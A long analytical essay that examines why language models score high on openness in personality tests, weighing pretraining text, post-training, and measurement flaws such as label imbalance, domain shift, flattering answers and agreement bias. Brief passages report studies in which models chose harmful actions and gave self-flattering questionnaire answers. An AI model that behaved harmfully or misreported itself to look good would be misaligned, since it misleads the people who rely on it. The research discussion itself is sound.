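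None of these versions was trained on an encyclopedia or news. Shakespeare belongs with books, but poetic drama is closer to the aesthetic side of openness than to the intellect facet. The style closest to an intellectual one is that of Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, and it raised openness by less than four points. The researchers also don't report how much text each version was trained on, so the sizes of the changes are hard to compare.

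The classifier may be misreading some of this text, because it was trained on Facebook updates, which don't resemble Elizabethan verse or pop lyrics. The Michael Jackson version scored 6.77 per cent on emotional stability, compared with 33.95 for ordinary GPT-2, which probably reflects the words of love songs more than a change of temperament. The openness gains could likewise come from a few old-fashioned or poetic words. The results still show that training on a distinctive style can change a model's openness score even when the prompts stay the same, and that the direction of the change depends on the style.

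### Text by people with known personalities

Researchers can also choose training text by the personality of its writers, so they don't have to guess whether a genre counts as open. In *Extroversion or Introversion?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected text from people whose MBTI type was known and used 80,000 samples for each trait, such as extraversion or intuition. They continued pretraining three chat models on these samples and compared the result with other ways of changing a model's test answers.

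Continued pretraining had the weakest effect. Describing the desired personality in the prompt worked best, followed by training on example answers and then by training with rewards for answers that showed the trait. There were only 2,500 example answers for each trait, far fewer than the texts used for continued pretraining, but they showed directly how a person with that trait would reply. Text by real introverts or extraverts mostly contains their opinions and stories, which give a model much less guidance on how to fill in a questionnaire.

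This counts against the simple idea that a model takes on the personality of whoever wrote its training text. It isn't a fair test of the conjecture itself, because Chen and colleagues used chat models that had already learned an assistant's manner, and their ranking combines four pairs of traits.

Karra and colleagues ran a similar experiment on base models, using the Big Five. They took written answers to questions about how people would act in situations chosen to reveal a trait, and trained models on the answers relevant to that trait. They write that this kind of training can change a model's personality scores but gives little precise control over the result.

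### How large an effect the conjecture needs

Changing the training text did not move models' self-described openness in a consistent direction. Training on Wikipedia raised openness, or its nearest equivalent, in one of Wang and colleagues' variants and in Bloom, but lowered it in the other variant and in OpenLlama. Training on Gutenberg books left it unchanged, and training on thoughtful tweets produced a lower score than training on superficial ones.

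The changes in openness after training on encyclopedias are also small compared with the gain the conjecture has to explain. Llama-3-8B would have to gain 0.87 points to reach an openness score of 4.0. Of the two Wikipedia variants, the one with the larger gain rose by 0.14, about a sixth of that, and the gain could be noise. The base model's score of 3.13 is close to the midpoint, which is evidence against the possibility that it had already gained most of the openness it could from encyclopedias.

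The effect on prose is larger, and training on Shakespeare raised the score in both models. This is evidence that training text can change how open a model's writing sounds. The evidence does not yet cover the kinds of text in the conjecture. Testing those would require repeated training runs with encyclopedias, news and a neutral control text.

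## Post-training as a rival cause

Llama-3-8B, the base model that Wang and colleagues started from, scored near the middle of the scale for self-rated openness. But most people only use assistants, which are base models that have also had post-training. If developers reward answers that sound curious and well informed, assistants could score high on openness whatever their pretraining text contained.

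### What post-training rewards

Post-training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the style of the example answers as well as their content. In preference tuning, an algorithm makes the answers that raters preferred more probable and the others less probable. Either stage can make the model more open even if nobody asks for openness. For example, if the preferred answers tend to explore more ideas, the model will start to do so too.

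Post-training can change a model's manner in ways its developer didn't intend. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions that flawed personality training made some OpenAI models bring up goblins far too often.

To find out what raters reward, Findeis and colleagues studied 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They had a language model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared its choices with the votes. Their measure is

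$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

where $\kappa$ is the agreement between judge and voters beyond chance, and relevance is the share of pairs with a clear choice. It runs from −1 to 1.

Voters favoured structured formatting (0.17), longer answers (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). They slightly disfavoured answers that admitted limits or uncertainty (−0.05) or ended with a follow-up question (−0.03). These preferences would make a model sound well informed, which is close to the intellect facet, but they wouldn't obviously make it curious, since asking questions is one of the plainest ways to show curiosity in a conversation.

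Post-training could raise or lower the openness score that a text classifier gives a model. In another set of 10,000 conversations, raters preferred more formal language, and formal prose shares some features with the writing of open bloggers, such as longer words. But an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that ran on Chatbot Arena was less formal and much more enthusiastic than the public version. It was also far more likely to use "I", "we" and "you", while open bloggers used fewer pronouns.

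*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) suggests that models may be open by design, because developers train them to give creative and intellectually curious responses. The suggestion comes from an experiment that changed models' internal features to strengthen or weaken a trait. Human judges identified the intended trait 65 per cent of the time for extraversion but only 30 per cent for openness. If a model is already very open, strengthening that trait may make little visible difference.

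The experiment didn't test that idea, and openness may simply be hard for judges to recognise. By one measure, changes meant to lower openness brought the text closer to a reference description of the trait than changes meant to raise it did, so the method may not have controlled openness well.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version is a more direct test. The tuned version starts as a copy of the base model, so the two have the same pretraining corpus, size and design. If $O$ is the openness score, then

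$$O_{\text{tuned}} = O_{\text{base}} + \Delta$$

and a different share of Wikipedia in pretraining can't explain the change, $\Delta$, because the share is the same for both. The comparison leaves the base model's own score unexplained.

Hilliard and colleagues tested eight such pairs, and their main table gives these openness scores for the models' prose:

| Base model | Base (%) | Tuned (%) | Change |
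|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 44.94 | 48.98 | +4.04 |
| Llama2-13B | 44.88 | 48.29 | +3.41 |
| Llama2-7B | 45.24 | 48.48 | +3.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.31 | 48.00 | +2.69 |
| Bloom-3B | 43.27 | 43.04 | −0.23 |
| Bloom-7B1 | 43.29 | 42.96 | −0.33 |
| Falcon-7B | 44.05 | 42.60 | −1.45 |
| Bloom-560M | 43.22 | 41.59 | −1.63 |

Openness rose in four pairs and fell in four. The gains were larger than the losses, and the largest gain was about the size of XLNet's lead over GPT-2, which is the strongest evidence for the corpus explanation. The eight base models came from four developers with different corpora, but they differed by only 2.1 points before tuning, compared with 7.4 after. For these models, post-training seems to matter more than the corpus. But the range across all the base models in the study, including the older XLNet, GPT-2 and OPT, is about eight points, so tuning is not the only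 source of large differences.

The rises in openness don't come from a general shift towards attractive traits. The three Llama 2 chat models gained openness but lost between 1.1 and 2.3 points of agreeableness. In the tuned Bloom models, called Bloomz, agreeableness rose by 3.4 to 5.5 points and emotional stability by about five, while openness fell slightly.

Hilliard and colleagues do not explain why openness fell in Falcon and Bloomz. Developers use different examples in post-training, and a model that learns mainly to give short, correct answers to set tasks would probably not sound more curious as a result. Elsewhere in their paper, the researchers write that developers deliberately build larger models to work as assistants, and that this strengthens beneficial traits. They therefore attribute openness in small models to the corpus, and cite post-training as one reason why larger models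 score higher.

Within each pair, the assistant is less likely than the base model to simply continue an unfinished sentence, so some of the change in openness could come from the kind of reply rather than from personality.

### Self-descriptions before and after tuning

The rise is clearer in questionnaire scores. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the BFI to six base models and their tuned versions. The base models were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in two sizes each, Mistral-7B, and OLMo2-7B. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation) and three randomness settings.

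Han and colleagues then checked how well the trait scores predicted whether a model was a base model or a tuned one. With $p$ as the probability that a model is tuned, and $O$, $N$ and $A$ as its openness, neuroticism and agreeableness in standard deviations, their result is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + 1.48\,O - 1.20\,N + 0.74\,A + \dots$$

If two models differ by one standard deviation in openness but match on the other traits, the more open one has about 4.4 times ($e^{1.48}$) the odds of being tuned, with a margin of error from about 2.1 to 9.2 times. Tuned models were also less neurotic and more agreeable, while extraversion and conscientiousness made no clear difference to the odds.

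Han and colleagues mistakenly read the coefficient of 1.48 as a typical gap of about 1.5 standard deviations in openness. The coefficient describes a change in log-odds, and converting it to a gap between averages would require further assumptions. Their chart of average scores does show that tuned models score higher on openness, but the size of the gap is less certain than they suggest.

Openness scores also varied significantly less across repeated runs in tuned models than in base models, as did scores for every other Big Five trait except agreeableness. The researchers give the overall reduction in variation as 40 per cent in their introduction but 60 to 66 per cent in a figure caption, so its size is unclear too.

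Steadier answers could raise the openness score without making a model any more inclined to call itself open. Suppose a model answers some items sensibly, with an average of 4.2, and the rest at random, with an average of 3. If $r$ is the share of sensible answers, the score is

$$O = 4.2\,r + 3\,(1 - r)$$

A base model that answers 20 per cent of the items sensibly scores 3.24. If tuning raises that share to 90 per cent, the score rises to 4.08, even though the sensible answers haven't changed. The lower neuroticism of tuned models fits this account, because random answers would also pull a low score up towards the midpoint. A base model's middling score may therefore hide a leaning from pretraining.

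### A test on which tuning lowers openness

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found the opposite. They developed TRAIT, the test of everyday situations that Xing and colleagues used in their experiment with tweets. On TRAIT, five tuned models averaged 56.3 on openness, below the 67.8 average of four base models. The tuned models were also more agreeable and conscientious, as one would expect of assistants.

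Those groups contain different models, so the matched pairs in the paper's appendix are better evidence. These are averages over three wordings of the prompt:

| Base model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 49.3 | −21.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.9 | 57.7 | −17.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 69.2 | 60.4 | −8.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 66.5 | 70.4 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.7 | 62.1 | +5.4 |

The direction was the same under all three wordings for every pair except Gemma. Hilliard and colleagues also studied Llama2-7B and found that tuning made its prose read as more open.

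The disagreement may come from the kind of question asked. In one TRAIT item, a visitor to a country fair known for its arts and crafts asks how to spend their time there. Talking to the artists or joining a craft workshop counts as a high-openness answer, while trying the most recommended food stalls or watching the main stage counts as low. An assistant that has learned to give safe, practical advice might choose the food stalls and still agree that it is curious about many different things.

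Results for the Mistral pair support this reading. Lee and colleagues also asked both models whether they would say certain things, such as that unorthodox ideas can have value. Tuning raised openness on these questions from 61.7 to 84.6 per cent, but lowered it slightly on the BFI, from 74.2 to 70.0, and by more than 20 points on TRAIT. Han and colleagues found that openness on the BFI rose on average across their six pairs, but evidently an individual pair need not follow the average. The tuned Mistral model is also a later version than the base model, so some of the difference may come from the update.

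Lee and colleagues traced the fall in openness to the tuning data. They trained a classifier on TRAIT's questions and used it to label the examples in Tulu2Mix, a collection for supervised fine-tuning. The share of examples labelled low in openness was 31 percentage points larger than the share labelled high. After Llama2-7B was trained on this collection, its openness score fell by 8.2 points under one wording of the prompt and by 6.0 on average. For seven of the eight traits that TRAIT measures, the score moved toward whichever label, high or low, was more common in the data.

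This suggests that the choice of examples can determine whether post-training raises or lowers openness, but the evidence is weaker on the size of the change. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of .79 across traits between the size of the imbalance and the size of the change, but only after excluding openness as an outlier. Their classifier may also label ordinary practical requests as low in openness, which would exaggerate the imbalance.

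They conclude that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the change and that preference tuning has only a marginal effect. That holds for the Llama2-7B series, where preference tuning lowered openness by a further 1.3 points on average. But in a series built on Mistral-7B, openness fell from 70.6 to 64.6 after supervised fine-tuning, then by a larger amount, to 56.2, after preference tuning.

### Traits that form before post-training

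A defender of the corpus explanation can reply that post-training has to work with what pretraining supplied. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that post-training selects one of the many characters a base model can simulate. On this view, an assistant can be open only because the corpus contained open people for it to imitate.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* supports part of this reply. A persona vector is a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a trait. To find one, the researchers had the model write some texts that showed the trait and others that showed its opposite. They then subtracted the average activity during one set from the average during the other:

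$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity as it writes should strengthen the trait in its text. The researchers repeated the procedure on copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points in pretraining. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or about 13 billion of the corpus's 5.93 trillion tokens. If Wikipedia and Wikibooks were spread evenly through the corpus, they would supply only about five million of those 13 billion tokens.

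Vectors from these early copies also worked in the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed each trait but did not erase the underlying pattern. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only impoliteness, and preference tuning did most to weaken evil and sycophancy. The main results held for a second model, Apertus-8B, although its early vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training.

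The study covered evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, but not openness. Its result can't be assumed to hold for openness, because the four traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil was fully effective after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A working vector also shows only that a model can express a trait when pushed to, not that it scores high on that trait.

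*The One-Word Census* (2026) offers similar evidence from answers to one-word questions. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer among language models 54 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. But the common answers already ranked high in the base model, and fine-tuning mostly made the model give them more consistently. If questionnaire answers behave the same way, a tuned model's "agree" may have already ranked high in the base model.

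But the same paper contains a counterexample. Asked to pick a word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was its top choice, at 14 per cent, even though the word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million tuning examples. Post-training can evidently make a model favour an answer that the base model almost never gave.

### When the corpus and post-training interact

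If post-training selects among characters, the two causes don't simply add up. Suppose a model's openness is a weighted average of a helpful expert's openness, $s$, and that of everyone else in the corpus, who average 3.0:

$$O = w\,s + (1 - w) \times 3.0$$

In one corpus the helpful experts are lively and score 4.3. In another they are dry and score 3.2. Before post-training, the expert has a weight of 5 per cent in both models. The same post-training then raises the weight to 90 per cent:

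| | Lively experts | Dry experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.07 | 3.01 | 0.06 |
| Tuned model | 4.17 | 3.18 | 0.99 |

Post-training raises measured openness by 1.1 points with the corpus that contains lively experts, but by only 0.17 points with the other corpus. Someone who compared only the base and tuned versions from the first corpus might credit the whole gain to post-training. The difference between the corpora has little effect on the base models' scores, but a large effect once post-training selects a character.

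Tice and colleagues observed an interaction of this kind, though for harmful behaviour instead of openness. They gave all four of their models the same post-training, on about 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Post-training reduced the effect of the corpus but did not remove it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training text included descriptions of well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

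Before post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions more often than the ordinary model, 51 per cent of the time against 45. After post-training, it chose them less often than the ordinary model, so nobody could have predicted the tuned models' order from the base models alone. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

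The defender's reply therefore keeps a role for the corpus but changes which text matters. The characters most like an assistant are people who answer questions, such as teachers, forum experts and advice columnists, and encyclopedias have none. Training on more Wikipedia would teach the model more facts but do little to determine whether the assistant is curious. A developer who wanted a brisk, practical assistant could still select a less open character from the same corpus.

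## How the measuring instrument can produce high openness

The corpus and post-training both change the model. A high openness score can also come from the test itself, if a classifier or questionnaire gives high scores to respondents who aren't especially open.

### An F1 score of 86 per cent

Hilliard and colleagues suggested that their openness scores might be high because their classifier was most accurate for openness. They report an F1 score of 85.96 per cent for that trait and between 56 and 70 per cent for the other four. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of the classifier's "high" verdicts that are correct. Recall, $R$, is the share of the truly high cases that the classifier finds. F1 is

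$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A classifier can get a good F1 score while ignoring the text. If it always answers "high", it finds every high case, so $R = 1$. Its precision is then the share of high cases in the data, $p$, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

With a share of about 75 per cent, this formula gives 86 per cent, the same as Hilliard and colleagues' result. The actual share is close to that. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, counted the labels in a *myPersonality* sample of 250 Facebook users and found that 176, or 70 per cent, had the "high" label for openness. The table uses their counts to work out what a classifier that always answered "high" would score:

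| Trait | Users with the "high" label | F1 for always answering "high" (%) | F1 of Hilliard and colleagues' classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 176 of 250 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Agreeableness | 134 of 250 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 130 of 250 | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| Neuroticism | 99 of 250 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| Extraversion | 96 of 250 | 55.5 | 63.5 |

The openness classifier beats this baseline by only about three points, and that lead is uncertain. Di Cursi and colleagues counted users, but if Hilliard and colleagues tested their classifiers on single status updates, people who post often would count for more. The lead would disappear if 75.4 per cent of the updates came from users labelled "high".

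The comparison assumes that the published figures are F1 scores for the "high" class. Hilliard and colleagues use only the heading "F1 Score" in their table, which could also mean macro F1, the average of the scores for the "high" and "low" classes. Always answering "high" would give a macro F1 of only 41 per cent for openness, so a macro F1 of 86 per cent would be impressive.

The "high"-class reading fits the evidence better. The older program that Hilliard and colleagues tried first scored 84 per cent for openness and between 36 and 61 for the other traits, and its scores rise almost exactly in line with the share of "high" labels. Macro F1 would not rise with that share like this. Di Cursi and colleagues also put the best earlier results on such tasks at around 60 per cent, so a macro F1 of 86 would be exceptionally high.

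An F1 score of 86 per cent also gives little information about how well a classifier recognises people who are low in openness. On these 250 users, a classifier would score 86 per cent if it correctly identified 150 of the 176 high users and 51 of the 74 low ones. It would get the same score if it correctly identified 172 of the high users but only 22 of the low ones, and so called most low-openness writers open.

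Accuracy is a poor explanation for a high average, because an accurate classifier would give low scores to text by people who aren't open. Only a bias towards "high" can make the scores of such text higher than they should be.

### What subtracting the prompt's score removes

The imbalance in the labels could create such a bias by making bland text look open. About 70% of the labels in this sample are "high", so a classifier trained on it minimises its errors by giving a probability close to 0.70 when a text contains no useful cues.

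Hilliard and colleagues' adjustment removes much of this bias, because a bland prompt and an equally bland completion both score 0.70, so their scores cancel out. But the adjustment isn't exact, because a probability of 0.70 can fall further than it can rise.

To see the effect, suppose that half of a model's completions contain some evidence of openness and the other half contain equally strong evidence against it. Classifiers of this kind typically add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and then convert the total to a probability. A probability of 0.704 corresponds to log-odds of 0.87. Adding one unit of evidence raises the probability to 0.866, while subtracting one lowers it to 0.467. The average is 0.666, so the adjusted score is

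$$0.666 - 0.704 + 0.5 \approx 0.46$$

A model with no leaning either way would therefore have a raw score of 67 per cent and an adjusted score of 46. This might be why Hilliard and colleagues describe openness as high although most of their published averages are in the forties, but without the raw scores this is a guess.

Di Cursi and colleagues point out that many people labeled "low" on a trait show it to some degree, because *myPersonality* scores are skewed and the dividing line is at the peak of the distribution. The openness classifier may therefore have learned to tell very open people from fairly open ones.

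### Formal prose and a classifier trained on Facebook

Domain shift occurs when a program processes a different kind of text from the kind it learned from. Hilliard and colleagues' classifiers learned from Facebook updates and then scored interview answers. The signs of openness on social media overlap with the ordinary features of informative prose, so such a classifier may give any formal text a high openness score.

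An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose Facebook users write an average of five articles ("a", "an" or "the") per 100 words, and each extra article adds 0.3 to the classifier's log-odds for openness. Most Facebook users differ by only one or two articles per 100 words, so article use has a modest effect on their scores. An interview answer with nine articles per 100 words has four more than average, which adds 1.2 to the log-odds. That is enough to raise the predicted probability of openness from 0.70 to 0.89, before the answer's topic has any effect on the score.

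Subtracting the prompt's score wouldn't remove this error. The prompt "My hobbies are" has no articles and is too short to have much style. The formality appears in the completion, so the adjusted score counts it as openness the model added.

The classifier was trained on Facebook text, so its F1 scores probably come from Facebook text too. If so, they don't measure how accurately it rates language models. It could separate open from less open Facebook users quite well and still misjudge every model that writes in complete, impersonal sentences.

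### Language models as personality judges

Using a large language model as the judge avoids training on Facebook posts, but it can introduce its own bias. Di Cursi and colleagues had GPT-4 and four smaller models judge whether each Big Five trait was present in personal essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. They scored the "high" and "low" verdicts separately, which reveals when a model does well overall by giving one answer too often.

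Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached an F1 score of at least 50 per cent for both classes. Most of these concerned openness or agreeableness, so openness seems to be one of the easier traits to recognise. But the only consistently balanced result was for agreeableness, and GPT-4's openness classifications of Reddit posts were lopsided even though the two classes were similar in size.

For the four smaller models, the researchers also tried a longer prompt that described each trait in detail and listed typical adjectives. It almost always helped the models find more people who were high in a trait, but made them miss more people who were low. A detailed description of openness may lead a judge to rate people as open more often. Di Cursi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 tended to predict socially desirable traits, including high openness.

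Language models that judge from written instructions make these errors, but a trained classifier like Hilliard and colleagues' may make different ones. These errors matter more for the newer studies that use language models as judges. If a judge tends to rate openness as "high", a model's measured openness can rise even though its prose hasn't changed.

### Flattering answers

On questionnaires, some assistants score higher on openness than people do. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average scores from 20 runs of the BFI on each of three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4.58 for openness, GPT-4o 4.68 and GPT-5 4.69, compared with 3.98 for people. Changing the randomness setting or the amount of reasoning barely changed the averages.

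The other traits help to show what might be behind this. Here the gaps are in human standard deviations:

| Trait | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap, GPT-4o | Gap, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 | 4.68 | 4.69 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.12 | 4.69 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 | 4.27 | 4.27 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
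| Neuroticism | 3.04 | 1.98 | 2.11 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Both models differ from people on four of the five traits, each time in the flattering direction. Social desirability, the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good, could explain all four gaps. Training on encyclopedias might explain the higher openness, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher conscientiousness and agreeableness or the lower neuroticism.

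*Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias "exceeds typical human standards"* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in *PNAS Nexus* that found this bias in language models. The models scored higher on traits that people value, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and lower on neuroticism, apparently because they detected that they were taking a personality test. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored about average on extraversion, so social desirability may not fully explain their scores.

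Most openness items have an obvious flattering answer. Few people would object to being called "curious about many different things", while "has few artistic interests" sounds like a criticism. Reversed items don't correct for this, because a respondent who wants to look good agrees with the first statement and rejects the second. If wanting to look good moves every answer half a point in the flattering direction, the openness score rises by half a point.

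Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, tried to reduce the problem with a forced-choice test. They gave six models three statements at a time, each about a different trait, and asked each model to rank the statements by how well they described it. The desirability ratings of the three statements were within two points of each other on a ten-point scale, so none was much more flattering than the others. They compared the results with ratings of the same 120 statements on an ordinary seven-point scale.

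Extraversion was much lower on the forced-choice test than on the rating scale, while openness was moderate on both, behind conscientiousness and agreeableness. This is some evidence that flattery had less influence on openness than on extraversion, but it can't show how much the rating scale inflated openness. On the forced-choice test, a model ranks positively worded statements in groups of three. The top one earns 1 point, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −1. The total is always zero, so a model can't score high on every trait, and moderate openness may only mean that it ranked reliability and kindness higher.

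Li and colleagues also took the desirability ratings from the same six models they tested. That makes sense if the aim is to balance what the models treat as desirable, but the models' ratings may differ from people's.

### Agreement with every item

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* concludes that models' answers deviate systematically from people's. Hilliard and colleagues describe the finding as models responding the same way to positively and negatively worded statements, whereas a person who agrees with one would normally reject the other.

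How far this raises a score depends on the balance of items. If a model adds $d$ points to every answer, and the scale has $n_+$ positively worded and $n_-$ negatively worded items, the score changes by

$$\Delta = d \cdot \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-}$$

The BFI has eight positive and two negative openness items. If a model rates its agreement with every item $d$ points too high, its openness score rises by $0.6d$, so a half-point tendency to agree would add 0.3. The newer BFI-2 has equal numbers of positive and negative items, so this tendency doesn't change the score.

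Agreement bias can't by itself explain the scores of the three OpenAI models. A model that answered 5 to every openness item on the 44-item BFI would score

$$\frac{8 \times 5 + 2 \times 1}{10} = 4.2$$

GPT-4o scored 4.68. If the study used that version of the questionnaire, GPT-4o must have disagreed with the negatively worded items at least some of the time, because even with a 5 on all eight positive items, its average answer to the two negative ones could be no higher than 2.6. Social desirability fits this pattern better, because it would lead a model to agree with flattering items and disagree with unflattering ones.

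Some models nevertheless strongly tend to answer positively and negatively worded items the same way. Li and colleagues reverse-scored the negatively worded items, then measured the gap between a model's average scores on the two sets. They divided the gap by 7, subtracted the result from 1 and averaged over the five traits, so that 1 means perfect consistency. On the rating scale, GLM-4-9B scored 0.853, GPT-4o 0.733 and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.333.

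Converted back into points, the average gap was 1.0 for GLM, 1.9 for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Llama. The largest possible gap is 6, so Llama's answers depended very little on whether an item was positive or negative. A model that answered 6.3 to everything would have about the same gap as Llama, and so would one that answered 1.7 to everything, because the measure doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. Part of the gap may also come from differences in content between the positive and negative items.

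### Wording and order

Small changes to a question can also change the answer. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give an example in which two statements with the same meaning produce different neuroticism ratings, and scoring a free-text answer produces a third. They argue that such tests partly measure the role that a prompt suggests to the model.

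Some rewordings have little effect. When Li and colleagues collected their desirability ratings, they compared first-person and second-person versions of 37 statements with each of six models. The rating changed by more than one point out of ten in only 8 per cent of the 222 comparisons. But these ratings concern how desirable a statement sounds, and a model's descriptions of itself might be more sensitive to rewording.

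Ma and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by measuring traits inside the model with persona vectors. A language-model judge scores the texts that show a trait and those that avoid it, and the vector then places the model's ordinary writing between the two:

$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{avoid}} + c\,(s_{\text{show}} - s_{\text{avoid}})$$

Here $c$ is the position of the ordinary writing, from 0 to 1. The result varies less with changes in wording, but it still depends on the judge. If the judge scores every text ten points too high on openness, both anchors rise by ten points and so does $\hat{s}$.

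The order of the choices also matters. Li and colleagues presented each group of three statements in all six possible orders, with the models' randomness set to zero. For each pair of statements, they checked how often the model kept to its more common ranking. DeepSeek-V3 did so 93 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 92 per cent and GLM-4-9B 78 per cent. Random ranking would give about 66 per cent, so order had a substantial effect on GLM's answers and a small effect on the larger models' answers.

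On an ordinary rating scale, a preference for a position can look like a personality trait. Imagine a model that picks the last option for a fifth of the BFI's openness items and otherwise answers in a way that averages 3.7. If the options run from 1 to 5, the last option is always "strongly agree", and those answers average 4.2 after reversal. If the options run from 5 to 1, they average 1.8:

$$0.8 \times 3.7 + 0.2 \times 4.2 = 3.80 \qquad 0.8 \times 3.7 + 0.2 \times 1.8 = 3.32$$

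The same model would seem about half a point more open with one layout than with the other.

Earlier items can also influence later answers if the model sees them. *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, explains that giving a model the whole questionnaire at once can skew its answers. After describing itself as curious, a model may describe itself as imaginative because that fits the earlier answer. Presenting each item in a separate conversation prevents this, but doesn't remove the effects of wording or option order.

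### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in English and Chinese

Translating a questionnaire rewords every item. In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers at a Chinese university of science and technology gave the BFI-2 in English and Chinese to five chatbots: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, a French assistant they also tested in French. They repeated each test 30 times, according to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.

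Openness changed in opposite directions in two of the chatbots:

| Chatbot | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

ChatGPT scored higher on openness than DeepSeek in English but lower in Chinese. Testing them in only one language would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other language.

A flawed translation alone can't explain this. If the Chinese items were harder to agree with, both chatbots should have scored lower in Chinese. Subtracting one chatbot's change from the other's removes any translation effect they share and leaves a difference of 0.71 + 0.43 = 1.14 points. The translation could contribute to this difference only if the chatbots interpreted the same Chinese wording differently. Agreement bias is also an unlikely cause, because the BFI-2 balances positively and negatively worded items.

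Perhaps the language of the question leads a model to answer like a typical speaker of that language. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans and South Koreans, in English and in Korean, on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries on all five traits, though its ratings were too high on average and varied less than people's. But if ChatGPT and DeepSeek had learned the same picture of a typical Chinese speaker, they should again have moved in the same direction.

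The explanation therefore must involve a difference between the two chatbots. Each scored higher in the main language of its developer's home country. DeepSeek may have learned from more or better Chinese text than ChatGPT, which would be an effect of the corpus. DeepSeek's developer may also have used more Chinese examples in post-training, so that its polished assistant character shows more strongly in Chinese. The scores fit both explanations, and neither involves encyclopedias in particular.

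Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, favour the training text as the cause of a similar result. They found that GPT placed more weight on relationships with others, and thought less analytically, when used in Chinese. A reply, *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025), objects that they used only 4 to 12 items per task and two models, so their results might reflect those particular models. The same objection applies here. The BFI-2 has 12 openness items, and repeating them 30 times makes their average more precise but doesn't show how the chatbots would answer other items. Results from two chatbots also can't establish that models are generally more open in their developer's language.

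### High averages and differences between models

A fault that raises every model's score by the same amount can create a high average, but it can't make one model look more open than another. If $T$ is a model's true openness and $b$ is the error of the instrument, the measured difference between models A and B is

$$(T_A + b_A) - (T_B + b_B) = (T_A - T_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

When models are compared, the errors in their scores cancel only if they are equal. The surplus of "high" labels in the Facebook data affects the scores of all 27 models in Hilliard and colleagues' study in much the same way, so it could help to explain high raw scores but not why XLNet outscored GPT-2.

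Agreement bias can explain both, because its strength varies between models. In Li and colleagues' results, the gap between positively and negatively worded items was 4.7 points for Llama and 1.0 for GLM. If agreement bias caused these gaps, it added about 2.3 points to each of Llama's answers and 0.5 to each of GLM's. With the BFI's mix of items, it would raise Llama's openness score by about 1.1 points more than GLM's on the seven-point scale, or roughly 0.7 on a five-point scale, which is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and people.

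Social desirability probably varies too, since post-training rewards answers that people like. It could cause part of the rise in openness that Han and colleagues found between base models and their tuned versions. The tuned models were also more agreeable and less neurotic, as we would expect from social desirability, but their conscientiousness did not clearly differ.

Domain shift is the fault most relevant to the comparison of XLNet, GPT-2 and OPT. If XLNet learned a formal style from encyclopedias and newswire, and OPT learned a casual one from Reddit comments, a classifier trained on Facebook data could rank them in the order that Hilliard and colleagues' conjecture predicts. The models' training text would still cause the difference in scores, but the classifier would have measured formality instead of curiosity.

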